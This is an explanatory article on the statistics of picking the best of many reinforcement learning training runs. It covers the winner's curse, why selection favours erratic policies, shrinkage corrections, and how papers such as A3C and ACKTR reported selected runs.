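# Selecting the best of many training runs: winner's curse and the selection of high-variance policies

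## Training runs, seeds and three kinds of luck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Chance has a large effect on the result. A developer who trains the same program ten times with the same settings usually gets ten different results, some of which may be useless. So developers often train many times and keep whatever scored best, which is called best-of-n selection. The winning score then overstates, on average, how good the winner is, an effect known as the winner's curse. The size of the overstatement, and whether the winner is still worth having, depend on where its high score came from.

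### The vocabulary, in a maze

In a small example maze, reaching the exit earns 100 points and each step subtracts one. An *episode* is one attempt, from the entrance to the exit or some other ending. The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode, so reaching the exit in 20 steps gives a return of 80.

The *policy* is the program's rule for choosing a move in each position. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A *training run* starts with a policy that moves more or less at random, has it play many episodes, and adjusts the weights so that moves which led to high returns become more likely. When the run ends, the developer saves the weights and the policy no longer changes. *Hyperparameters* are the settings the developer picks beforehand, such as the size of each adjustment. The *random seed* is the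 number that starts the random number generator and so fixes the run's random choices.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) use a maze much like this one in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* and compare the learning program to a laboratory rat. An algorithm with all its hyperparameters set corresponds to a subspecies, and each training run produces one animal. A researcher has to observe many rats to learn how clever the subspecies is.

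In *evaluation*, the developer runs the saved policy for some number of episodes without further learning and averages the returns. An average over five or fifty episodes is only an estimate of the policy's true mean, which is the average return it would get over infinitely many episodes.

A training run produces many policies, because the weights keep changing, and performance can fall as well as rise. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) examines how common software libraries choose which policy to return. Some return the last one, others the one with the best recent training episodes, and others the one that did best in separate test episodes played at intervals. A developer who trains only once may therefore still be picking the policy with the highest score. This is often worth doing. Over 30 seeds on each of seven simulated control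 tasks, choosing by separate test episodes gave a better policy than either alternative in about two thirds of the comparisons.

### Where chance gets in

The initial weights are random, so two runs begin with different clumsy policies. The program then explores by sometimes trying a random move to find out what happens, and one early turn can change what it sees from then on. Patterson and colleagues liken these two sources to nature and nurture. The environment may also be random. For example, the maze might have a shortcut over an icy ledge where the walker sometimes slips. After training, chance also affects the test results, because the walker may slip in one test episode and not in the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), an early study of the problem, named both the environment and the learning process as sources of variance.

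Researchers have not settled which source of randomness matters most. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments that varied one source at a time. When every source was controlled, repeated runs were identical. Random initial weights produced more spread than random exploration, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) worked with simulated robots that learn from camera images. They trained pairs of programs that shared their initial weights and first experience, with all other randomness independent. The scores within a pair showed almost no correlation, so the start of a run does not seem to predict its score in that setting. A seed identifies one particular sequence of chance events, and a developer who changes anything else about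 the training cannot expect a seed that did well before to do well again.

### Training luck, evaluation luck and behavioural variance

Suppose most runs in the maze learn a 30-step route, for a return of 70, but one run finds a 20-step route by chance during early exploration and ends with a policy that returns 80. This is *training luck*. Its benefit is stored in the saved weights, so the policy still returns 80 in later tests and on other machines. But another run with the same settings will probably end on the 30-step route.

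Another run learns to use the icy ledge. That route takes 10 steps and returns 90, but one time in ten the walker slips on the last step and falls into a pit. The episode then ends without the prize, and the penalty for the ten steps leaves a return of −10. The true mean is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80. Suppose the developer tests this policy on five episodes. The chance of five crossings without a slip is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and in that case the score is 90, ten points above the true mean. The difference is *evaluation luck*, which is specific to those five episodes, and a fresh set of episodes will score 80 on average.

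The ledge policy's returns also vary widely from one episode to the next. This spread is its *behavioural variance*, a property of the policy that does not depend on how well anyone has measured it. After ten thousand test episodes, the evaluation luck has shrunk to almost nothing and the developer knows that the mean is 80, but the walker still falls one time in ten, and whoever uses the policy bears that risk. The spread also made the lucky test possible, because a policy that returned exactly 80 every time would always score 80 in testing. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction, measuring variability across training runs separately from variability across repeated plays of one fixed policy.

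A policy's test score is the method's average, plus training luck, plus evaluation luck. Bjorck and colleagues show that the score of a single run on k test episodes has variance A + B/k, where A is the variance of the true means between runs and B is the average variance of returns within one run. More test episodes reduce B/k but don't change A.

The proportions vary widely between tasks. For a simulated walking body, A was about 80,000 and B about 1,900, so with ten test episodes per run, evaluation luck accounts for well under 1% of the variance. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, A was about 35,000 and B about 176,000, so evaluation luck accounts for a third. These figures are rough because they come from only ten runs with ten episodes each. Still, if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several walkers, most of its lead is real, whereas part of the highest-scoring arm's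 lead will disappear when it is tested again.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested whether a lucky seed produces a better network, using image classifiers, with test pictures in place of test episodes. For each of several lengths of training, Jordan trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their randomness, and split the test set into two halves of 5,000 pictures. If a lucky seed produces a better network, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. After short training they did, but after the full training the advantage almost vanished. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by 0.02%, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Rerunning such a training to find a lucky seed is therefore wasted effort. However, Jordan also found that fine-tuning runs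 of BERT-Large, a large language model prone to unstable training, did differ in real quality.

Both kinds of luck can turn up on one workbench. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a cheap robot arm to put a green ball in a basket, by imitation of human demonstrations and without any reward, and made twelve repeat tests of trained models on the same ten ball positions. The two counts differed by two successes out of ten on average. One model scored 7 and then, six days later, 2. Much of that 7 was probably evaluation luck, though in six days other conditions can shift too. Another model scored 0 and then 0 again, while a model trained in the same way from a different seed had scored 6. There the bad luck lay in the training, and it stayed. (Both of the retested models came from seed number 3, with different amounts of data, which is a fair sign of how little the number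 itself means.)

### "This policy is good" and "this method is good"

People use a top score to support two different claims. The first is that the saved policy will do well when someone uses it. The second is that anyone who trains with the same algorithm and hyperparameters can expect similar results. In the maze, the first claim is true of the policy that found the 20-step route, but the second would be false because the method usually produces a 30-step route.

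Claims about the policy and the method also require different evidence. For the policy, the developer needs a fresh evaluation on episodes that weren't used to choose it. Testing a claim about the method requires fresh seeds, meaning new training runs that played no part in the choice, because even a long fresh evaluation of the winner still includes its training luck.

A method's best run can misrepresent the method. *Why2Speak* (2026), for example, compares two reward rules, with three training runs under each. On one measure of behaviour, the runs under one rule scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the runs under the other scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The best runs tie, while the averages differ by almost 0.06. Three runs per rule is still a small sample, and with only one run of each, either rule could have come out ahead. The paper concludes that a single run may reflect noise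 in the training more than the reward rule.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, draws a similar distinction for language processing. Bethard considers it safe to try several seeds and keep the best model, and recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. Bethard considers it risky to compare two methods by varying only the seed, because a method includes all its possible settings and seeds sample only a small part of them. The tuning advice holds where runs differ in real quality. For classifiers like those in Jordan's main experiments, runs barely differ in real quality, so tuning only finds the seed that suits the test set.

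In reinforcement learning, runs often differ in real quality because some fail outright. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN, a standard algorithm, on a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs ended far below the rest. Failures at that rate are easy to miss, since ten runs will contain none about 60% of the time. On other simple tasks, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump straight off a cliff. In the walking task of Bjorck and colleagues, several of 40 runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those had still learned nothing after 1,000. The cause was mostly numerical saturation, which stalled learning, and a set of modifications cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three. Better training can reduce the need to select, but until it does, a developer with unreliable runs has to search through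 them for a good one, as Chan and colleagues point out.

The other reason is that a developer usually deploys only one policy. A method's average over ten runs is the right number for a research paper, but it isn't a policy that can be deployed. Some developers let several trained networks vote, but most have to pick one, and picking at random would be unwise because one of the ten may fail badly.

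### Erratic policies and a taste for risk

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest expected return. By that standard, a policy that always returns 80 and a policy that returns 90 or −10 with a mean of 80 are equally good. Which of them a run ends on depends on what it happened to find while exploring, so a run can learn the ledge policy without any preference for risk. An agent that preferred risk would need an objective that counts spread as a gain. It would then take the ledge even when the ledge was worse on average, say with a slip one time in five and a mean of 70.

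Two policies can have the same expected return but differ in reliability. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, illustrate this with an imaginary kitchen robot. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other mornings, while another cooks a decent breakfast every day. The expected return is the same, but most people would prefer the second. They also measured the spread of returns on a simulated four-legged robot with noise added to its movements. The returns of policies trained with an algorithm called TD3 typically differed from their median by about 108 points, with an average near 5,000. For evolution strategies, which search by trying many small changes to the weights, the typical difference was less than one point, with an average near 4,300. Neither algorithm was rewarded for erratic behaviour. Flageat and colleagues propose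 scoring a policy by its average return minus a multiple of its spread, with the user choosing the multiple.

Selection favours erratic policies only when some policies' scores vary more than others'. In some environments every policy has the same spread, for instance when the only noise comes from a faulty sensor that disturbs all rewards alike. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) warn in *Let's Play Again* that choosing a model by its highest score favours models with variable scores, and that choosing by the average of a limited number of games has the same effect to a lesser degree.

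Suppose that ten training runs in the maze produce five policies that take the safe 20-step route and five that take the ledge, all with a true mean of 80. The developer tests each policy on five episodes and keeps the one with the highest average. A ledge policy that completes all five episodes without falling scores 90 and beats every safe policy, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 99%. The developer therefore almost always selects a policy that scored 90 in testing but falls into the pit one time in ten, even though both training and selection aimed only at a high average.

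## Why the top score is inflated and tends to belong to an erratic policy

In the maze, the safe policies and the ledge policies had the same true mean, so a developer who picked a ledge policy lost reliability but, on average, no reward. With slightly different numbers, the same selection method picks policies that are also worse on average. This only happens when some candidates' scores are noisier than others, whereas the winner's curse occurs under almost any conditions.

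### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a developer tests n policies with true means μ₁ to μₙ and gets the scores X₁ to Xₙ. Each score is fair taken by itself: if the developer repeated one policy's test many times, its scores would average out at its true mean. Now take the policy that is really the best. The highest score on the list is at least as high as this policy's score, because this policy is on the list. That holds every time anyone repeats the whole exercise, so it also holds on average:

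E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ)

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. The winner's own true mean cannot be higher than the right-hand side, while its score averages at least that much. The score is therefore too high on average, unless the best policy comes top (or ties for top) every single time. Nothing in the argument requires the noise to follow a bell curve, to be equal across policies or to be independent between them.

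The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When builders bid for a contract and each makes some error in estimating the cost, the lowest bid usually comes from a builder whose estimate was too low, and that builder may lose money on the job. Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse when one person compares several options. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that "curse" does not mean a bad decision. Choosing the option with the highest estimate may be the best anyone can do with the data, and the mistake is to believe the estimate afterwards.

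Gelman worked on this problem with Rogard and Lu, looking at plans that contain many separate choices. The errors don't cancel over many choices, because each choice pushes the estimate upwards. Suppose a developer has two equally good policies for each of 50 games, tests them with noise of 10 points, and keeps the higher scorer in each game. Each winning score is 5.6 points too high on average, and so is the average over all 50 games. Adding more games makes that average more precise but doesn't reduce the 5.6-point bias.

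### How much of the lead is real

The size of the effect is easiest to work out if everything follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If n numbers are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest has an average value k. For two numbers k is 0.56, and it rises more and more slowly as n grows.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the policies' true means (training luck) and s that of the test noise (evaluation luck). In the notation of Bjorck and colleagues, τ² is A, and s² is B divided by the number of test episodes, so the scores have standard deviation √(τ² + s²). The top score is on average k√(τ² + s²) above the mean of all the policies. True differences make up τ²/(τ² + s²) of the variance in the scores, and under normal distributions the same fraction of any policy's lead is real on average. The winner's lead therefore splits into two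 parts:

- The winner's true mean exceeds the average policy's by kτ²/√(τ² + s²).
- Its score overstates its true mean by ks²/√(τ² + s²).

With 20 policies and τ = s = 10, the top score is 1.87 × 14.1 = 26.4 points above average. Half of this, 13.2 points, is real, and the other half will vanish in a fresh evaluation. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of policies.

| Policies (n) | k | Top score above average | Real part |
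|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 26.4 | 13.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 35.5 | 17.7 |

Selection clearly helps here, since even the best of five is 8 points better than a policy picked at random. A developer with 20 policies can do better still by training more policies or by testing the existing ones more. Training 80 more raises the winner's true lead from 13.2 to 17.7 points and raises the overstatement by the same amount. Testing the existing 20 on four times as many episodes halves s to 5, which raises the winner's true lead to 16.7 points and reduces the overstatement to 4.2. Test episodes are usually much cheaper than training runs, so more testing is often the better choice.

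The simulated walker and arm of Bjorck and colleagues differ widely on this scale. If a developer trained 20 of each and tested each one for ten episodes, the formulas give the best walker a score about 529 points above average, of which only one or two points would be evaluation luck. The best arm would score about 428 points above average, of which 143 would be luck. These numbers are rough, partly because failed runs stretch the distribution downwards, which makes the winner's lead smaller than it would be under a bell curve with the same spread.

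Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, first consider three options that are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst who estimates each with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. They then space the true values evenly apart. Their original figures for this case were too low because of a simulation mistake, so the ones here come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). With steps of 1 between the true values, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average (the original paper had 0.22). Even with steps of 2, where the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, the winning estimate is 0.21 too high on average.

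Because k grows with n, top scores from searches of different sizes are not comparable. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, with τ = s = 10 for both, and a researcher reports the best of 100 runs for one and the best of 5 for the other. The first will look 19 points better. This gap comes entirely from the number of runs, although about half of it is a real difference between the two winning policies.

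Clary and colleagues connect picking trained policies to an older analysis by Jensen and Cohen (2000), who called best-of-n selection a *multiple comparison procedure*. Jensen and Cohen were writing about programs that learn rules from data, and they traced three familiar failings of these programs to treating the maximum of many scores as if it were a single score. The programs base rules on the wrong variables. They overfit, adding details to a rule that match only accidents in the data. They also oversearch, ending up with a worse rule because they looked through more candidates.

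Jensen and Cohen discuss one remedy, the Bonferroni adjustment, which makes the significance test stricter as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 20 policies are no better than an existing one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one policy passes. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings that chance below 5%. The adjustment makes a false claim of improvement less likely, but it does not reduce the inflation in the winner's score.

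### Ten steady policies and ten gamblers

In the calculations so far, every score had the same amount of noise. When that is true and the distributions are normal, the policy with the highest score also has the highest expected true mean, so no other choice would be better.

Suppose training produces ten steady policies, which return 10 in every episode, and ten erratic policies, which return either 18 or 0 with equal chance. An erratic policy's true mean is 9, so every steady policy is better. The developer tests all twenty for the same number of episodes and keeps the one with the highest average.

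| Episodes per policy | Chance that a given gambler averages above 10 | Chance that a gambler comes top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 38% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 14% | about 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | about 0.2% |

After ten episodes, the typical winner is a gambler with seven or eight successes. The winning score averages about 13.3, but the winner's true mean is almost always 9. The developer would have done better to pick at random, since that would give a steady policy half the time.

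A hundred episodes are enough to compare one gambler with one steady policy fairly well, with the wrong answer only 14% of the time. But the developer is choosing among ten gamblers, and only one of them needs to be lucky. The test also improves slowly because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. A gambler's returns have a standard deviation of 9, so its average has a standard deviation of 2.8 after ten episodes, 0.9 after a hundred and 0.28 after a thousand. After a hundred episodes, the luckiest of ten gamblers is still, on average, about 1.4 points above its true mean. The gap the developer has to detect is only 1 point, so that is enough to beat the steady policies. The gamblers lose their advantage somewhere short of 200 episodes, and the test becomes reliable only well beyond that.

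A larger search needs a longer test. With a hundred gamblers and a hundred steady policies, a gambler would win practically every time if each policy were tested for 100 episodes. With 1,000 episodes each, a gambler would win about 2% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the smaller search.

The same arithmetic appears in the study of business competition. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a model that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991, in which each firm's performance is a random draw and firms differ in both their average and their spread. As the number of competitors grows, the average matters less and less, and in the limit the top firm is likely to be the one with the largest spread, whatever its average. The formula for k makes it clear why. The best of n draws is about k standard deviations above its group's mean. If one group's mean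 is lower by d but its standard deviation is higher by δ, its best member pulls ahead on average once kδ exceeds d, and k keeps rising with n. (The gamblers are a little different in that they can never score more than 18, so there is a ceiling on what luck can do for them.)

Scores can vary across training runs because the policies really differ or because of luck in evaluation, and a list of top scores doesn't show which. Suppose one algorithm produces policies with a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, another produces policies with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and the tests are long enough to make evaluation luck negligible. The best of 20 runs averages about 59 with the first algorithm and 73 with the second. The developer should take the second algorithm's winner because it really is better and will stay better when retested, even though anyone with time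 for only one run should use the first algorithm. Selection favours the less reliable training process in this case because its best policies are better. When the variation comes from evaluation luck, selection favours policies with unreliable scores, and the winner's score tends to overstate its performance.

### Discounting each score by its own noise

To remedy the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler adjust each estimate before choosing, which they describe as a form of disciplined skepticism. They use Bayesian statistics, which combines new data with what was already plausible. In the normal case, the developer multiplies a policy's lead over the average by τ²/(τ² + s²), using that policy's own s. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every score towards the average and pulls the noisy ones furthest.

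*How much do you believe your results* gives an example with 2,000 imaginary medical trials. The true quality of the treatments has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the trials measure it with noise of standard deviation 1, and the other half with noise of standard deviation 3. All the most impressive results come from the noisy trials, although those treatments are no better on average than the others. Shrinkage halves the results from the precise trials and cuts those from the noisy trials to a tenth. The ten highest adjusted results are then almost certain to come from the precise trials. The single highest is likely to come from a precise trial even if the treatments in the noisy trials are better on average by one standard deviation.

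With shrinkage, the developer in the gambler example would choose a steady policy. The twenty true means average 9.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. A gambler with eight successes in ten episodes scores 14.4, but that score is so noisy that shrinkage keeps only 3% of its lead over the average, which gives an adjusted estimate of about 9.65. A steady policy's score has no noise, so its estimate stays at 10. This takes no extra testing, but the developer has to keep the individual returns, which show the 18s and 0s, and not just the averages.

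The adjustment doesn't depend on the number of candidates. When τ = s, the developer should believe half of the winner's lead over the average, whether it beat 4 rivals or 99. The best of 100 has a larger lead, so the same fraction removes more points. The discount applies to every policy, including one chosen at random, because any score well above average is probably lucky to some extent. After making this adjustment, the developer doesn't need to lower the winner's score further to account for its having been selected.

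That conclusion depends on getting τ right, and the developer has to estimate it, usually from the scores. If their variance is 200 and the returns within each policy imply a noise variance of 100, the remaining 100 is the estimate of τ². With only ten or twenty policies, this estimate can be far off. Suppose the developer believes that τ is 10 when it is really 5, with s = 10 and 20 policies as before. The top score will be about 20.9 points above average, the developer will halve this to 10.4, and the winner's true lead will be 4.2. The adjusted figure is much closer than the raw one, but it is still more than twice the true lead.

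Selection can also make the value of s too low, because it favours policies that happened to look steady. After three episodes each, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the ten gamblers has returned 18 every time. Its record then shows a perfect average and no spread, so a developer who estimated the noise from that record alone would not discount the score. The same problem arises with the ledge policy in the maze after five safe crossings, and a policy with rarer and larger losses can keep a clean record for much longer. Applying one typical discount to every policy makes the winner's estimate more realistic but leaves the order unchanged, so the lucky gambler still comes first.

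### When a very high score is a bad sign

If the developer doesn't know which policies are noisy, a very high score suggests that a policy is one of them. In the imaginary trials, suppose a reader sees a result but doesn't know whether its trial had a noise of 1 or 3. A moderately good result could have come from either kind of trial, but a spectacular one almost certainly came from a noisy trial, so the reader should discount it more. By the formulas in *How much do you believe your results*, a result of 2.5 implies an expected quality of about 0.64, while a result of 4.5 implies only about 0.52. The expected quality does not get back to 0.64 until the result is above 6. If the noise can take any of a wide range of values, with no upper limit, the expected quality may never return to its earlier peak. In one version of the example, it is highest for a result of about 2.8 and lower for every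 result above that.

Denrell and Liu reached a similar conclusion in 2012 with a model of success. As Liu and Tsay explain it, performance in the model depends on merit and on how strongly a person's setting amplifies early luck, for instance through word of mouth. Merit varies less than amplification does, so the very top performers are mostly those whose luck was amplified most, and the group just below them has the highest expected merit. Liu and Tsay cite figures for 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 placed between 40 and 45 on average with their next single, and acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single.

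Liu and Tsay's model, which they apply to citations of academic papers, puts the dip in the middle of the range rather than at the top, much like the trials with only two levels of noise. Whether the best performer is worse than the second best therefore depends on how much the noise differs between candidates and how often extreme luck occurs. Luck with a long enough tail can weaken the link between performance and skill even when it has the same distribution for everyone. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) prove that if half of a population is skilled and luck is long-tailed, the skilled share of those above a bar falls back towards one half as the bar becomes very high. If luck is normally distributed, the share keeps rising.

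The developer can run a trained policy again under the same conditions. A thousand fresh episodes would show that the winning gambler averages about 9, not 14.4, but retesting the winner would not find a better policy. On average, nearly four of the ten gamblers outscore every steady policy after ten episodes each, and 79% of the time gamblers take all of the top three places. In that case, a developer who retests only the top three will find that they all disappoint, and will have to go further down the list to find a policy that returns 10.

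## The A3C paper of 2016: averaging the best five of fifty runs

A developer can retest trained policies, but a reader of a research paper has only the scores that the researchers chose to report. In reinforcement learning, these have sometimes come from the best few of a larger number of runs. A prominent case is *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), which introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). In A3C, several copies of the program play at once, each in its own copy of the game, and all of them update one shared network. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with A3C and three simpler methods built on the same plan on Atari video games.

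### Fifty runs against five

Mnih and colleagues compared their new methods with DQN on five games, plotting score against training time for each game. Every curve is an average of five runs. The DQN runs used different random seeds with the same fixed hyperparameters. For each new method, they ran 50 experiments per game and averaged the best five. Each experiment had its own random initial weights and learning rate, the hyperparameter that sets how far the weights move at each adjustment. They drew the learning rates at random between 0.0001 and 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, so a rate was as likely to fall below 0.001 as above it.

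The caption states all of this, but the figure still compares ordinary DQN runs with those settings to the top tenth of A3C runs. If the 50 scores differed only by normally distributed luck, the best five would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so two equally good algorithms would appear that far apart. Selection also makes the result look more repeatable than it is. The average of five ordinary runs varies by 0.45 standard deviations from one repetition to the next, while the average of the best five of fifty varies by less than 0.3.

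Other graphs in the paper also average the best runs, but this does less harm because both sides of each comparison are inflated. To measure how much a method gains from more parallel copies, Mnih and colleagues compared the method with itself, using the average of the best three runs. If scores are normally distributed, that average would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. In a car-racing test, they averaged the best five of fifty runs for all four new methods. Only the comparison with DQN sets selected runs against unselected ones.

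### Luck or tuning?

The 50 runs differed in learning rate as well as in luck, so the figure of 1.7 standard deviations doesn't measure how much the A3C curves overstate performance. Discarding runs with a bad learning rate is ordinary tuning, and DQN's fixed settings had presumably also been tuned somewhat.

Suppose that half of the learning rates work, giving scores that average 400 with a standard deviation of 20 between seeds, and the other half always score 0. The average of all 50 runs is 200, and the best five average about 427. Of that 227-point lead, 200 points come from avoiding bad learning rates and only 27 from lucky seeds. If the learning rate made no difference, the whole lead of the best five would come from luck. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from a curve that shows only the average of the best five.

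Plots published by Mnih and colleagues make it unlikely that the best five runs were rare successes among many failures. For A3C on five games, they plotted all 50 scores against learning rate, and they gave similar plots for the other three methods. Each game had a wide range of learning rates in which all the A3C runs scored well, and almost no run with a learning rate in a good range scored zero. However, each run had both its own learning rate and its own initial weights, so to judge the effect of the seed alone, a reader has to treat runs with neighbouring learning rates as repetitions.

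A better design would use the 50 runs only to choose a learning rate, then train new runs at that rate with fresh seeds. There should preferably be more than five new runs, since Patterson and colleagues consider five too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

The paper's best-known result comes from a table of 57 Atari games, not from the graphs. Mnih and colleagues tuned the learning rate and one other setting on six games, kept them fixed for all 57, and tested the final weights, so 51 of the games were not used for tuning. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the version of A3C with a built-in memory averaged 623% after four days on 16 processor cores. The best earlier method, a variant of DQN, averaged 464% after eight days on a graphics processor. The DQN variant had the higher median, 128% against 113%, so the claim that A3C beat the state of the art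 depends on the mean, which a few games with huge scores can dominate. This weakness in the claim is unrelated to best-of-n selection.

### Giving the baseline the same advantage

One way to measure the effect of a selective protocol is to apply it to the older algorithm too. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* for SUNRISE, a method for learning Atari games from little experience. SUNRISE's reported score on each game came from the best of eight hyperparameter settings for that game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues put SUNRISE's baseline, an algorithm called DER, through the same procedure with a dummy hyperparameter, which made the eight "settings" eight batches of identically configured runs. This selection alone raised DER's scores by a large part of SUNRISE's reported improvement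 over DER.

They found a more striking mismatch for another method, CURL. Its developers had evaluated each run ten times during training and reported the highest result, which reflects evaluation luck as well as the ups and downs of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published figures, although CURL had looked better when the two were scored by different rules.

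Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation*, avoided that kind of mismatch in their own selective table. They introduced ACKTR, a relative of A3C that calculates each adjustment to the weights more carefully. Their reporting rules varied from experiment to experiment:

| Experiment | Runs behind each ACKTR result |
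|---|---|
| Six main Atari games | Average of 2 seeds |
| Remaining Atari games | 1 seed |
| Simulated robots, 1 million steps | Average of 3 seeds |
| Simulated robots, 30 million steps | Average of the best 3 of 8 seeds |

The last of these selects twice. Wu and colleagues kept the best three of eight seeds, which would average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean if scores were normally distributed across seeds. They also scored each seed by its highest average reward over any ten consecutive episodes of training. They applied the rule to ACKTR and its rivals, A2C (a version of A3C whose copies update in step) and TRPO. The rewards were close. On a four-legged robot called Ant, for example, ACKTR scored 4,622, A2C 4,871 and TRPO 5,095. Wu and colleagues claimed that ACKTR learned faster. On Ant it first reached an average reward of 3,500 after 3,660 episodes, while TRPO needed 60,156.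 The choice of seeds is very unlikely to have produced this sixteenfold gap.

Even when the same rule applies to all, picking the best three of eight seeds favors whichever algorithm has the larger spread, and the table doesn't show the five discarded seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* warns that choosing the top trials can mislead, citing both the A3C and the ACKTR papers.

Some researchers defend the practice as a way of coping with failed runs. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) rejects reporting only the best run but recommends averaging the top few when seeds are scarce. In its example, algorithm A scores 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, while algorithm B scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. B is better, but with five seeds each on one task, the plain average puts A ahead 38% of the time because B happened to fail more often. Averaging only the best two of each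 five cuts this to 16%.

The example works because both algorithms fail equally often. If A scored 0.9 every time, its true mean would be 0.9 against B's 0.5, but the best two of five runs would still favour B 81% of the time. So the top few runs are a good guide to how well an algorithm does when it works, but a poor guide to how often it works.

### The mean or the best

Researchers had already had the same argument in evolutionary computation, where programs search for good solutions by random variation and selection. Eiben and Jelasity argued in 2002 that average performance often matters little in practice. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) quotes their reasoning that users are often interested in the best solution found in a given number of runs or days, which Eiben and Jelasity call peak performance. For example,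 someone who needs a delivery route can run the program overnight and keep only the shortest route.

Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, set out to refute the main argument for reporting the best result. According to the 2022 article, they object that another researcher cannot reproduce a best result, because it depends on the number of tries and on a rare event in those particular tries. They accept, however, that running an algorithm N times and using the best result is "perfectly legitimate", and that a proper methodology should account for the practice.

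Eiben and Jelasity are right about what the user wants, but one best score is weak evidence of the result the user will get. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by treating "run algorithm A N times and keep the best" as a new algorithm, Aᴺ. The highest of N scores is the result of a single run of Aᴺ. Because Aᴺ is random, measuring how good it is takes several runs. Fifty runs of A therefore provide five trials of "train ten and keep the best", or one trial of "train fifty and keep the best".

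The defence of peak performance is also weaker in reinforcement learning than in the field where it began. Anyone can measure the length of a delivery route exactly, so the shortest of fifty routes is as short as its score indicates. But the highest of fifty policy scores usually includes some evaluation luck, which won't carry over when someone uses the policy.

Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, suggest reporting quantiles. If a quarter of all runs reach a certain score, the chance that at least one of ten runs reaches it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Other researchers can check the quantile with new runs, and users can calculate what to expect from any number of runs. Ivković and colleagues also consider a wide spread of scores a possible advantage for a user who keeps the best run. They would publish a best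 result only when it beats every known solution to a problem, because it then adds to what is known about the problem, regardless of how the algorithm usually performs.

Quantiles are also useful when scores are lopsided. The 2022 article ran seven algorithms 101 times each on 20 test problems, and the mean and the median gave conflicting results on six of those problems.

### The expected best score

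A related proposal reports how the best score can be expected to grow with the number of tries. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, developed it for language processing, where researchers commonly try many hyperparameter settings and report only the winner. The best of n independent tries is at or below some value v only if all n tries are. If F(v) is the probability that one try scores at most v, the probability for the best of n is therefore F(v)ⁿ. Dodge and colleagues estimate F(v) by the share of observed scores at or below v. When B scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the estimated expected best of n is a weighted average of them, in which the j-th score has the weight

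(j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ

With n = 1, every score has the same weight and the result is the ordinary mean. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top scores. The calculation needs no extra training, because it uses runs the researchers have already done and would otherwise leave out of the paper. The tries must be independent, as they are when a computer draws the settings at random, so the calculation doesn't suit a search in which a person looks at each result before choosing the next setting.

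The resulting curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues made 50 random tries each with a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network to rate the sentiment of film reviews. The simple classifier had the higher expected best accuracy for up to about ten tries, and the neural network did better with more. A paper that reported only the best of 50 would favor the neural network, even though the simple classifier would be the better choice for a reader who could make only five tries. They also compared three ways of representing words, measuring the budget in time instead of tries. One was best with under two hours, another with between about six hours and a day, and the third with ten days.

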